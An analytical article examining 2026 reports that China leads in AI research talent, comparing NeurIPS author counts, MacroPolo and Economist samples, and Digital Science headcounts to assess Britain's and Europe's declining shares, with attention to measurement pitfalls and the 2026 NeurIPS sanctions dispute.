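# Britain's and Europe's share of the world's AI researchers, and the 2026 reports on China's lead

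## What the March 2026 article said about Britain, and how AI researchers are counted

A country's share of the world's AI researchers can mean the percentage who come from that country or the percentage who work there. Most estimates start from published papers because papers list their authors' names and institutions. In March 2026, the London business newspaper City AM reported two estimates that put China far ahead. It argued in a short article, *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, that leading researchers increasingly train and stay in China instead of moving to Britain or Europe.

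One of the estimates is The Economist's own analysis of authors at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a large and selective yearly AI conference. The other comes from Digital Science, a research technology company that counts people through their recent publications. City AM does not always name the source of a figure, though other reports fill some of the gaps. Its claims are:

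- Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 "began their careers in China", up from 29% in 2019. This is The Economist's figure. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the 2025 value as 51%.
- Nine of the ten undergraduate institutions with the most authors at that conference are Chinese. Tsinghua University comes first, and no British university makes the list. This too is The Economist's.
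- China has more active AI researchers than the US, Britain and Europe combined. The data are Digital Science's, and The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* carries the same comparison.
- Nearly 70% of researchers with a Chinese first degree were still in China in 2025, more than double the 2019 percentage, and around three-fifths stayed there for further study. City AM names no source, but the figures appear to describe the same conference authors, so The Economist's analysis is the likely one.
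- About 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China. Again there is no named source, and again The Economist is the likely one.
- Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against about 30% in the West. This is probably Digital Science's: Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, the company's announcement of an earlier report, called China's AI workforce young and fast-growing.
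- About 40% of Chinese university students take science, technology, engineering or maths, roughly double the Western proportion. No source.

City AM also expects the gap with Britain to widen, which fits The Economist's conclusion that China's lead over the West will grow.

### Where Britain is in all this

The City AM article is about Britain, but it gives no percentage for Britain's share, only "a small share" and "a far smaller share". It also gives no British figure for any earlier year, so it can't show that Britain's share is falling, although a reader could easily think it does.

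An earlier figure did exist, for the 2019 conference. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, traced the careers of 675 authors from that conference and broke them down by the country of their first degree. In the breakdown, which the economics site Econlib reproduces, Britain's share is 4%, or about 27 people. Even with perfect random sampling, an estimate based on so few people could be off by about one and a half percentage points in either direction, so a later figure of, say, 3% would not be good evidence of a decline.

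The word "overtakes" is also out of date, because China had passed Britain by both place of work and first degree by the start of the period that City AM compares. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) ranks China second to the US, and so ahead of Britain, by where the 2019 authors worked. Of those authors, 29% had taken their first degree in China and 4% in Britain. China's later rise did not obviously come at Britain's expense either. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that Britain became a slightly stronger destination for these researchers between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in China more than doubled.

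The suggestion that researchers now stay in China "rather than moving to Britain or Europe" is probably true of some, but Britain never had many Chinese researchers among the authors at this conference. In 2019, according to MacroPolo, about 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees were in the US and 34% were in China, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries. If the share staying in China has since risen to nearly 70%, an increase of about 36 points, then at most 10 of those points came from countries other than the US, and at least 26 came from the US. This arithmetic is rough, because the 34% and the 70% come from different studies. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which used an earlier sample of 69 Chinese-born researchers, found that only 7% of them, or about five people, had gone to graduate school outside the US and China, in Australia or Britain.

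Two of City AM's phrases also need correcting. "Began their careers in China" means took a first degree there. This is clear from the 29% given for 2019, which matches MacroPolo's figure for first degrees; China's share of the 2019 authors by place of work was only 11%. "Presenting researchers" means people who wrote accepted papers, most of whom never give a talk, because the conference selects only a small fraction of its papers for oral presentation. MacroPolo found that Chinese-born researchers were about a quarter of all authors at the 2018 conference, but only 10 of the 113 whose papers were chosen for a talk.

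### NeurIPS and MacroPolo's three measures

NeurIPS began in 1987 and was a small meeting for most of its history. NeurIPS (2025) lists 1,354 attendees in 2010, 13,000 in 2019 and about 26,000 registrations for 2025, when the conference met in San Diego and Mexico City. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept a minority. In 2025 the main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.5%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

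Analysts use NeurIPS as a sample because it is selective. The acceptance rate was 21.6% in 2019, and MacroPolo took researchers with accepted papers to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. This is more an assumption than a measurement, because the acceptance rate applies to papers rather than people, and a paper's authors can range from a senior professor to a first-year doctoral student. The sample also leaves out people who never submit to NeurIPS. The programme chairs wrote that growth has made reviewing noisier, with less experienced reviewers handling more of the work. The sample's main advantage is that the conference happens every year, so analysts can repeat the count and compare results.

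Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study from September 2026, uses the same method as MacroPolo, which closed in 2025. The analysts record three countries for each author. They treat the country of the first degree as the researcher's origin, the country of the graduate degree as the place of training, and the country of the current institution as the place of work. Work includes study, so a doctoral student at Oxford counts as working in Britain.

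The same researcher can count for different countries depending on whether a table records origin, training or workplace. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) recount in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took a first degree at Tsinghua, went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate, and returned to China to start the company. He counts for China by origin, the US by training and China by work. A hypothetical researcher with a first degree from Warsaw, a doctorate from Edinburgh and a job in California would count for Poland by origin, Britain by training and the US by work, so a table of origins or workplaces would not show the years in Britain.

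Because so many researchers move between these stages, the three measures rank countries differently. In the 2019 results given by Sheehan and Zhuang, China led by origin with 29%, ahead of the US with 20% and Europe with 17%. By country of work, the US led with 59%, followed by China with 11% and Europe with 10%. ("Europe" here excludes Britain, which MacroPolo listed separately, and apparently includes Switzerland.) Training helps explain the reversal. Nearly 60% of the Chinese-born authors in MacroPolo's sample from the 2018 conference had gone to graduate school in the US, and most people who train there stay to work.

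Rankings by origin and by place of work can differ more when more researchers move abroad. In 2019, 53% of the authors worked outside the country of their first degree. By 2022, MacroPolo reported, this had fallen to 42%. In City AM's figures, China accounts for half of all authors by origin and 37% by place of work, a smaller gap than in 2019, when the shares were 29% and 11%.

A researcher's first degree is a stand-in for origin, so a Chinese teenager who comes to London for a bachelor's degree may be counted as British. MacroPolo tried to correct for this in 2019 by using the location of the researcher's secondary school, but often could not find it.

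The country where a researcher works is harder to assign. MacroPolo's 2019 rule assigned a company's researchers to the country of its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. Kaiming He was at that laboratory when he and his colleagues published ResNet, which 凤凰网 describes as the most cited research paper of this century. The rule therefore treats one of China's best-known pieces of AI research as American. A researcher at an American company's laboratory in London would also count towards the American total. The 2020 report uses headquarters for one chart and physical location for another, so a reader has to check which applies before comparing figures.

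### Share against number

Suppose the world has 1,000 researchers in some field and 60 of them work in one country. Some years later the field has 4,000 researchers and the country has 160. The country's share has fallen from 6% to 4%, even though its number of researchers has nearly tripled.

A country's share falls whenever its own growth is slower than the field's. In this invented case, the field grew fourfold while the country's number of researchers grew by a factor of about 2.7. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that the country was in decline, even though its universities were fuller than ever.

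Real counts also show a group's share falling while its numbers grow. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, drawing on MacroPolo's data, reported about 100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees in 2009, or 14% of the total, and nearly 1,000 in 2018, or a quarter. Over the same period, the share of authors with first degrees from elsewhere fell from 86% to about 75%, while their number rose from roughly 600 to nearly 2,900.

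The conference has grown even faster since. MacroPolo counted 3,824 authors in 2018, excluding those whose papers were selected for talks, and Carnegie counts 25,677 for 2025, though the later total seems to cover more of the conference's tracks. A country with 150 authors in both years would have fallen from about 4% of the total to 0.6%. It would have needed more than 1,000 authors in 2025 to keep its 4% share. When the field grows this fast, almost any country other than China is likely to lose share, so a falling share alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong in that country.

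Neither a country's share of researchers nor its total number measures who has moved. The 100 researchers gained in the invented example could all be the country's own graduates, with arrivals from abroad down to zero, or they could nearly all be foreigners. City AM writes that Britain has historically relied on international talent. If so, these two possibilities would have very different implications for Britain. Distinguishing between them requires data on flows, meaning the people who arrive, leave or stay over a given period.

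Is Britain's or Europe's share of the world's AI researchers falling? Is the number of researchers there falling? Are researchers who once would have come now staying away? Answering the first question requires two percentages from counts that follow the same rules, and answering the second requires headcounts. The third is the hardest to answer because it concerns people who never arrived, who don't appear in a list of who works in Britain today.

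## The Economist's count of authors at the NeurIPS conference

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, published online on 25 March 2026, draws on two easily confused datasets from the December 2025 conference. The first counts papers by the country where the first author works. It lists countries individually and includes a figure for Britain. For the second, the newspaper drew 600 papers at random and traced where their authors, almost 4,000 researchers, had studied. The claims about where researchers train and whether they stay come from this second dataset, and The Economist reports the sample's results only for China and the US.

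### First authors by country of work

In 2025, for the first time, more papers had first authors in China than in either the US or Europe. The table gives The Economist's numbers for the nine largest countries and the EU total. The shares and per-head rates follow from those numbers and rounded current populations.

| | First authors, 2025 | Share of total | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
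| China | 2,152 | 37.3% | 1.5 |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% | 5.3 |
| EU members | 550 | 9.5% | 1.2 |
| South Korea | 244 | 4.2% | 4.7 |
| Britain | 230 | 4.0% | 3.3 |
| Germany | 210 | 3.6% | 2.5 |
| Singapore | 157 | 2.7% | 26 |
| Canada | 140 | 2.4% | 3.4 |
| Switzerland | 129 | 2.2% | 14 |
| France | 103 | 1.8% | 1.5 |

The country totals add up to 5,763 first authors, 473 more than the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS reports accepting. The conference has three tracks, and the newspaper probably counted papers from more than one. It may also have counted some first authors twice because they hold posts in two countries. Hong Kong and Taiwan have no entries of their own, so China's total may include them. None of this makes much difference to Britain's share, which would be 4.3% if the total were 5,290.

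The figure for Europe depends on which countries it includes. The EU's members have 550 first authors, and adding Britain, Switzerland and Norway brings the total to 911, or 15.8%. Switzerland has more first authors than France. Within the EU, Germany and France supply 57% of the first authors, followed by Italy with 53 and the Netherlands with 37. Spain has 20, Poland 11 and Ireland one, and seven member states have none.

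Britain has about a ninth as many first authors as China but more than twice as many per million inhabitants. The US is ahead of Britain on both measures, and Britain would need about 370 first authors to match the American rate per head. The EU's rate is slightly below China's, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's remark, based on Digital Science's data, that China still trails the West per head. Germany's rate is above China's and France's is level with it, so the low EU average comes mostly from the south and east.

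City AM's claim that China is overtaking Britain therefore holds only for totals. The total matters more to a company that needs to hire hundreds of researchers, or to anyone guessing where the next breakthrough will come from. The per-head rate is a better guide to how well Britain is doing for its size.

First authors are a minority of the people who write these papers. In a count of first authors, a paper with a first author in Beijing and four co-authors in London counts once for China and not at all for Britain. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from a website that compiles conference statistics, counts every author and lists 12,046 at institutions in China, 9,058 in the US and 1,044 in Britain. Counting every author widens China's lead over Britain from 9 times as many to nearly 12 times as many, probably because Chinese papers tend to have longer author lists.

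### Britain's number rose while its share fell

The Economist's chart also ranks countries in 2016, 2019 and 2022, but it gives numbers only for 2025. Paper Copilot has numbers for 2016, 2019 and 2023 as well. Its 2022 numbers aren't usable, since they place only 21 authors in Britain and 153 in China. Each year it lists the eight countries with the most authors, so the table gives Britain's percentage of those countries' authors instead of the world's. The numbers of accepted papers come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*.

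| Year | Britain | China | United States | Germany | Britain's share of the eight largest | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 166 | 104 | 1,019 | 52 | 10.5% | 568 |
| 2019 | 436 | 728 | 2,992 | 181 | 8.4% | 1,427 |
| 2023 | 665 | 3,633 | 5,834 | 454 | 5.5% | 3,218 |
| 2025 | 1,044 | 12,046 | 9,058 | 924 | 4.0% | 5,275 |

China passed Britain between 2016 and 2019. Britain's number of authors grew more than sixfold between 2016 and 2025, but its share fell by more than half. Britain dropped from second place to fourth, behind South Korea. Since 2019 its number of authors has grown by about 16% a year, but the number of accepted papers has grown by about 24% a year, and the average paper also has more authors.

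The decline in share is probably real, but its size is less certain. Paper Copilot's figures depend on how completely the conference's records list authors' institutions, and coverage may differ between years. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had its own entry in 2019, with 152 authors, but is missing from the 2025 list of largest institutions, where Google has 550. If the site placed DeepMind's staff in Britain in 2019 and Google's staff in the US in 2025, some of Britain's apparent loss is only a change of label. Even if the site counted all 152 in Britain, leaving them out would lower Britain's 2019 share from 8.4% to 5.6%, which is still above its 2025 share of 4.0%.

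Germany did better than Britain. It had 3.3% of the eight countries' authors in 2016 and 3.5% in 2025, so it kept pace with a conference that grew about ninefold. France did worse than Britain. It had 269 authors in 2019, about 5% of the eight-country total, but by 2025 it had dropped off the list, which means it had fewer than Australia's 455. So a European country could keep its share even as China rose and the conference grew, though Germany started from a low base.

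### Where the 600 papers' authors studied and stayed

The Economist copied MacroPolo's method to compare its sample with those from 2019 and 2022. Its staff used AI and manual searches to find each author's degrees. China's share of first degrees rose to 51%, while the American share fell from about 20% in 2019 to 12%. Tsinghua graduates made up 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American institution.

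The retention rate for China, meaning the percentage of authors with a Chinese first degree who work there, rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Some of the rise may come from people staying who would once have left, but the rate can also rise without anyone changing plans. Suppose 100 authors have Chinese first degrees and 34 of them work in China. If nobody moves and another 100, all doctoral students at Chinese universities, publish their first papers, the retention rate rises to 67%.

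Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on the roughly one hundred Chinese-born authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been working in the US, and found that 87% were still there in 2025. With so few departures, most of the rise seems to have come from newer researchers. The timing fits too. MIT Technology Review described second-tier Chinese universities rushing to open AI degree programmes after the government announced its national AI strategy, and students from those programmes would have started to reach the conference a few years later.

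Timing also counts against one of The Economist's explanations. The newspaper cites American funding cuts, visa uncertainty and growing suspicion of Chinese researchers' loyalties, and gives the example of Purdue University, which withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese. But retention rose by 34 points, and about 24 of those came between 2019 and 2022, too early for events in 2025 to explain. The pandemic, which closed borders and delayed visas, might explain a few of those 24 points.

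Return migration has grown too. Among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had gone back by 2019 and 28% by 2025. The Economist interviewed some early-career returnees, who mentioned jobs, interesting work and family. It also describes official schemes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. But returnees make up a fairly small part of the workforce in China. About three-fifths of authors with Chinese first degrees stayed in China for further study, so at most two-fifths took a graduate degree abroad. If 28% of those came back, returnees account for at most 11 of the 68 points in the retention rate. The other 57 or more come from people who never left for a degree.

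#### Did Britain and Europe lose these researchers?

City AM thought so, and The Economist's percentages allow a rough check. Of every 100 authors in 2025, 51 had a Chinese first degree, and about 35 of those worked in China. American institutions employed 32 of the 100, and roughly 35% of these, or 11 people, had a Chinese first degree. That leaves about 5 of the 51, or a tenth, working in other countries.

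That matches the tenth in MacroPolo's 2019 data, and MIT Technology Review's figures for the 2018 conference imply about the same. So nearly all of the rise in China's retention rate seems to have come from a fall in the US share. Because the group has grown so much, the other countries almost certainly have more Chinese-trained researchers than in 2019.

This calculation multiplies rounded percentages from a sample, so the tenth could easily be off by several points. It also groups Britain and Europe with Singapore, Canada and others, and Britain's portion may have shrunk while Singapore's grew. But The Economist's data show no sign of a large group of Chinese researchers who used to come to Europe and now stay at home.

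### What sampling error means for Britain

The Economist gave no British figures from the 600-paper sample, and sampling error is a good reason not to want them. If a share *p* of authors work in Britain and the sample holds *n* independent people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 4% and *n* at 4,000, the margin is 0.6 percentage points, and the sample would include about 160 people in Britain.

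The authors aren't independent, though, because The Economist sampled papers, and co-authors often work in the same building. If each paper's authors all worked in one country, the sample would be equivalent to only 600 independent draws, and the margin would be 1.6 points. The true margin is somewhere between that and the margin for independent authors, perhaps about one point. A British share of 4% could then come out as 3% or 5% by chance, a range as wide as many of the changes people would want to detect.

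Retention in Britain would be harder still to measure. If the sample contained 100 authors with British first degrees and half of them worked in Britain, the margin of error would be about 10 points, even before allowing for shared papers. MacroPolo's 2019 sample had about 27 such people, which gives a margin of 19 points. A change in British retention of less than about 20 points between the two samples, such as a fall from 60% to 45%, would therefore be hard to tell from chance.

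China's figures don't have this problem. Even if the sample is equivalent to only 600 independent draws, the margin of error on China's 51% is 4 points, much smaller than the 22-point rise since 2019. The first-author count doesn't have this problem either, because it is not a sample. It can be wrong about where people work, and an unusual year can push a small country up or down, but it is the better of the two datasets for Britain.

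### A two-to-one lead by 2028?

According to The Economist, China-based researchers could outnumber America-based ones by two to one by 2028 if the past decade's trend continues. The ratio in 2025 was about 1.2 to 1 by both the newspaper's first-author count and its figures for all authors (37% in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones). Paper Copilot's count of all authors gives a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

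The ratio of Chinese to American authors in 2028 depends on what "if the trend continues" means. China's share of authors by country of work rose from 11% in 2019 to 37% in 2025, while the American share fell from 59% to 32%. If each share keeps changing by a constant number of points a year, the ratio will be 2.7. If the ratio itself keeps growing by a constant percentage each year, it will be 2.9, but if it grows by a constant amount, it will reach only 1.6. If Paper Copilot's counts of Chinese and American authors each keep growing by a constant amount a year, the ratio will be 1.5.

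Two to one is near the middle of this range, so the projection is plausible. It requires the number in China to grow about 20% a year faster than the number in the US, down from about 36% between 2019 and 2025. But it is still a guess, because three years is a long time at this conference. If the American share kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero in the early 2030s, which nobody expects. Events can also break the trend without changing how many researchers either country has, as the dispute over sanctions in 2026 showed.

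According to The Economist's figures, the combined share of all countries other than China and the US rose from 30% in 2019 to 31% in 2025. If China keeps gaining mainly from the US, a two-to-one lead need not mean a further fall in Britain's share.

### The case against NeurIPS as a yardstick

The Economist concedes that the conference may not represent the whole field, for two reasons. Scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Chinese companies also tend to release their models openly and publish about them, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. Both factors would make China look stronger relative to the US. The secrecy could also lower Britain's count, since London has large industrial laboratories.

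The Economist gives figures for two groups of people whom a conference count can miss. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. At NeurIPS, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. The gap suggests that conference authors are a poor guide to who builds the most capable American models, although the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, who would lower the percentage. By contrast, a leaked list of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China.

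Growth has also changed the conference. It received about nine times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2016. The acceptance rate stayed between about 20% and 26%, but ten times as many people now get a paper in. NeurIPS's programme chairs wrote that in 2025 they had to recruit more area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role. If reviewing becomes more random, a country's share of accepted papers will move closer to its share of submissions. That would make the promotion problem worse by favouring whichever country has the strongest incentives to submit.

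A researcher's country of work is also getting harder to define. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed the institutions listed on all the accepted papers of 2025 and noted a growing number of authors with two affiliations, often a university post and a job at an AI company. A professor in London who also works for an American company could count for Britain, the US or both, depending on the counting rule. Praas and colleagues also found that leading research is concentrating in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco.

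China's rise also shows at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, where China overtook the US earlier than at NeurIPS. In Paper Copilot's *EMNLP 2021 Venue Overview* the US leads China by 2,311 authors to 2,032. A year later Paper Copilot has China ahead by 2,802 to 2,633. At NeurIPS the US still led by about 2,200 authors in 2023. So the choice of conference affects the year in which China overtook the US, but not the direction of the shift. The choice may matter more for smaller countries, because a country with a few strong groups in one subfield can do well at one conference and poorly at another.

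The NeurIPS count is good evidence that China has gained a lot of ground in published AI research, and fair evidence that Britain's share of it has fallen. It is weak evidence about who works at the companies that build the most capable models. First authors are often doctoral students, so the count is also a better guide to where people are training than to where the most experienced researchers are.

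### The 2026 sanctions dispute

A dispute that the conference's organisers caused two days before The Economist's article appeared will make the next count harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS Foundation published a handbook on 23 March that tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US government database of restricted organisations. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them large telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule effectively barred Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from submitting papers.

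The China Computer Federation, a professional body, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology, which has close ties to the government, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would spend the money on conferences that respect Chinese scholars' rights. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the association would also stop counting papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assessed applications for research funding. At least six scholars said publicly that they had turned down invitations to serve as area chairs.

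The organisers backed down within days. NeurIPS apologised and said that, because of a miscommunication with its lawyers, it had linked to the wrong sanctions tool, one much broader than the law required. The Wire China reported that the correct list covers groups such as drug traffickers and terrorists. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* noted that the handbook still places the foundation under US jurisdiction, and some researchers had suggested moving it abroad. The Wire China wrote in April that the fallout had persisted despite the reversal.

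The Economist had named career incentives as a reason why Chinese researchers might be over-represented, and within a day of publication the association, an influential Chinese body, announced a decision on funding that would weaken those incentives. If a fifth of the papers with first authors in China had gone to other conferences in 2025, and nothing else had changed, China's share would have been 32% instead of 37%, and Britain's would have been 4.3% instead of 4.0%, even though neither country would have gained or lost any researchers.

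It is not yet clear whether anything like that happened in 2026, because no breakdown of the conference's authors by country appears to have come out by early December. Individual institutions have begun to publish their own counts. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) lists 110 papers, 94 in the main conference and 16 in workshops. That is a lot for one German centre, but it can't be turned into a share without totals for other countries.

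## Digital Science's count of active AI researchers

Digital Science's July 2025 report, *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*, puts the number of AI researchers at 30,000 in China, 20,000 in the EU and 10,000 in the US, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. These totals cover journals as well as conferences, so they include many researchers who never appear at NeurIPS. They do not support City AM's claim that China has more active AI researchers than the US, Britain and Europe combined, because the EU and the US together match China even without Britain.

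Daniel Hook, Digital Science's chief executive, wrote the report from the company's research database, Dimensions. Neither Future Campus nor the company's announcement gives a number for Britain. Hook's totals imply about 1.6 active researchers for every AI paper published in the US in 2024, and 2 for every paper in the EU. Britain published 2,747 papers that year, according to a passage from the magazine Science quoted in the blog post *China tops the world in artificial intelligence publications, database analysis reveals. Really!* (2025). At those ratios, Britain would have between 4,300 and 5,500 active researchers. The table uses a rough estimate of 5,000, and its last column compares the number of NeurIPS first authors in 2025 with each total.

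| | AI papers, 2024 | Active AI researchers | Per million inhabitants | NeurIPS first authors per 100 active researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23,695 | 30,000 | 21 | 7 |
| EU | 10,055 | 20,000 | 44 | 3 |
| United States | 6,378 | 10,000 | 29 | 18 |
| Britain | 2,747 | about 5,000 (estimate) | about 70 | about 5 |

By these numbers, China had about 5,000 fewer researchers than the other three combined. The Economist made its comparison in March 2026, probably with newer data from Digital Science, and China could have closed much of the gap by then. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, found that China's output of AI articles grew by 119% between 2019 and 2024, or about 17% a year, while American, British and German output grew by 6% to 8% a year. If the numbers of researchers grow at similar rates, China would catch up in just under two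 years. So the 2026 claim may be true, but China's lead would be narrow.

It is also possible that someone confused the number of researchers with the number of papers. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) made the claim about publications, and Hook's data support it, with 23,695 papers from China and 19,180 from the other three combined. Digital Science was more cautious in its announcement, saying only that China "matched" their combined output.

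In the per-head column, the EU has about twice China's rate of active AI researchers. This is why The Economist could write that China trails the West per head, although the EU is slightly behind China at NeurIPS.

### From papers to people

Dimensions links publications to grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents. Digital Science finds the AI papers in it with software that assigns each paper to one or more Fields of Research, the categories of a standard Australian and New Zealand classification. The software is trained on papers whose fields are already known. *Recategorising research* (Porter, Hawizy and Hook, 2022) describes how the company rebuilt this training set after the classification changed in 2020.

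Software and people often classify the same paper differently. The review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes a comparison between Dimensions' labels for papers in the journal Nature and the subjects their authors chose. The two matched fully for 27% of papers and partly for another 59%. The papers came from every science, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the software recognises AI in particular.

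The choice of categories matters more. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence* used the same database but included six fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, and four applied fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry. By that definition, China published nearly 60,000 papers in 2023, two and a half times Hook's figure for the following year. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports an even broader count of 273,900 publications from China in 2024, taken from a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a division of the publisher Springer Nature.

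China leads in all three counts, but by different margins. It has about 42% of the world's papers in Hook's data and 29% in the white paper. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, which is also broad, China has 25% of all AI articles from 2019 to 2024, against a combined 22% for the US, Britain and Germany. Adding the rest of the EU would probably put the Western total ahead. China's lead over the US, Britain and the EU combined therefore seems to depend on a narrow definition of AI.

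(Draux also reports 772,000 American papers for 2014–2023, far ahead of China's 465,000. This doesn't fit Draux's own yearly figures. It would mean an average of 77,000 American papers a year, more than China published when it led the world in 2023.)

Counting the researchers behind these papers requires another step, because many people share a name and one person can publish under several versions of theirs. Dimensions' software groups papers into personal profiles using co-authors, institutions, topics, journals and years of activity. According to its help pages, Dimensions does not merge two profiles if there is any doubt that they belong to the same person, so one researcher may have several. Digital Science's announcement of a talk about these mistakes, *Who wrote what?*, also mentions profiles that combine the work of several people.

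A headcount is too high when one researcher's papers are split across several profiles, and too low when several researchers are merged into one profile. These errors could be largest for China, where many researchers' names are the same when written in Latin letters. Digital Science is preparing an update to how Dimensions identifies authors, which could change a country's total even if no researchers have moved.

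Neither the announcement nor the news coverage includes the rule for how recently or how often someone must have published to count as active. The rule may be fairly strict. Hook counts only 1.3 Chinese researchers for every Chinese paper, although most AI papers have several authors. He counts 10,000 researchers in the US, barely more than the 9,058 authors that Paper Copilot lists at American institutions for NeurIPS 2025 alone. Either Hook leaves out people who publish only occasionally, or Dimensions misses a lot of conference work. Either way, 30,000 is too low an estimate of the number of people in China who do AI research.

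### Britain publishes more, and its papers attract attention

Britain's AI output, like its number of NeurIPS authors, is rising, but more slowly than some other countries'. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that British AI articles increased by 48% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for the US and 43% for Germany. Over the same period, India's output tripled and China's more than doubled, so Britain's fell by about a third relative to China's. In Draux's data, India had also overtaken Britain by 2023, when India published more than 17,000 papers, up from under 4,000 a decade earlier.

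The change is larger over a longer period. An earlier Times Higher Education analysis, which used the Scopus database, counted about 10,100 British AI papers for 2011–2015 and just over 41,000 Chinese ones, a ratio of about one to four. The ratio in Hook's figures for 2024 is about one to nine. The databases differ, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but British research was not shrinking in the meantime. Draux found that the number of AI research grants in Britain doubled between 2012 and 2020, while the number in the EU stayed fairly flat. These figures don't measure how much money the grants provided.

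Hook calls Britain "small but globally impactful". Ellis explains that this is based on "attention-per-output metrics", which compare the citations a country's papers receive with the number of papers it publishes. Britain also scores well in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data, where its articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 34.2 citations, slightly above America's 33.9 and well above Germany's 27.1, China's 22.3 and India's 11.4.

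Joint papers probably raise Britain's average more than a few famous papers do. With more than 77,000 British articles in the count, even a paper with 30,000 citations would add only 0.4 to the average. But when British and American researchers write an article together, its citations count in full towards both countries' averages, and researchers in small countries tend to write a larger share of their papers with foreigners. Part of Britain's high average therefore comes from work done partly in other countries.

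China's citation record has improved a lot. In 2011–2015 it published the most AI papers but ranked 34th for citations per paper, adjusted for subject and year. Hook now finds that China receives more than 40% of the world's citations to AI research. Since it also publishes about 42% of the papers, its average paper is cited about as often as the world average. Researchers often cite colleagues in their own country, which helps a country as large as China, so its share of citations is weaker evidence of influence abroad than it first appears.

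Hook also counts 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, and says research in the West is concentrated in fewer places. Ellis gives no comparable counts for Britain or the EU. Britain would need only about 18 such institutions to match China in proportion to its output.

### Publishing researchers and leading researchers

Digital Science counts twice as many active AI researchers in the EU as in the US, but the EU has less than a third as many first authors at NeurIPS as the US.

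Most of this gap probably arises because the two counts include different people. Someone who applies standard machine learning to crop yields and publishes in an agricultural journal may count as an active AI researcher, but is unlikely to have a paper at NeurIPS. Like the NeurIPS count, the US total probably also misses people at secretive companies. The Carnegie Endowment concludes from its study of leading researchers that the US and China are extending their lead while Europe falters, a conclusion that Hook's headcount would not suggest.

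The EU's 20,000 researchers are a strength for a government that wants hospitals and factories to use AI, but a few hundred exceptional people may matter more for building the most capable models. China's lead in volume has not yet put it ahead in building those models. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index ranks China first in publications and patents, but that in March 2026 the best American model still scored 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking of language models.

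### What a large student share predicts

If City AM's student shares (nearly half in China, about 30% in the West) apply to the 2025 totals, China has about 16,000 researchers who have finished their studies, and the US, the EU and Britain together have about 24,500. Even if China's total has since caught up with theirs, China would have only about three-quarters as many researchers past the student stage, so any lead it has in active researchers would come from its larger number of students.

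A database of papers doesn't record age or job title, so analysts usually estimate career stage from the time since a person's first publication. Hook may have done the same, though Ellis doesn't describe the method. An experienced researcher can then look like a student if the database divides their papers between two profiles. For example, a professor who changes institution and field might get a second profile whose first paper is from last year.

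China's high student share could mean that people leave research soon after graduating, or that the number of researchers is growing fast. Suppose that the number of researchers is constant, students publish for four years, and graduates publish for another *L* years on average. The student share is then 4 ÷ (4 + *L*), so a share of 30% means that *L* is about nine years, and a share of nearly half means that it is a little over four. But China's numbers are growing, and fast growth also raises the student share, because each new class is larger than the ones before it. The percentage alone can't separate these explanations, although the growth in Chinese output suggests that expansion accounts for much of the high share.

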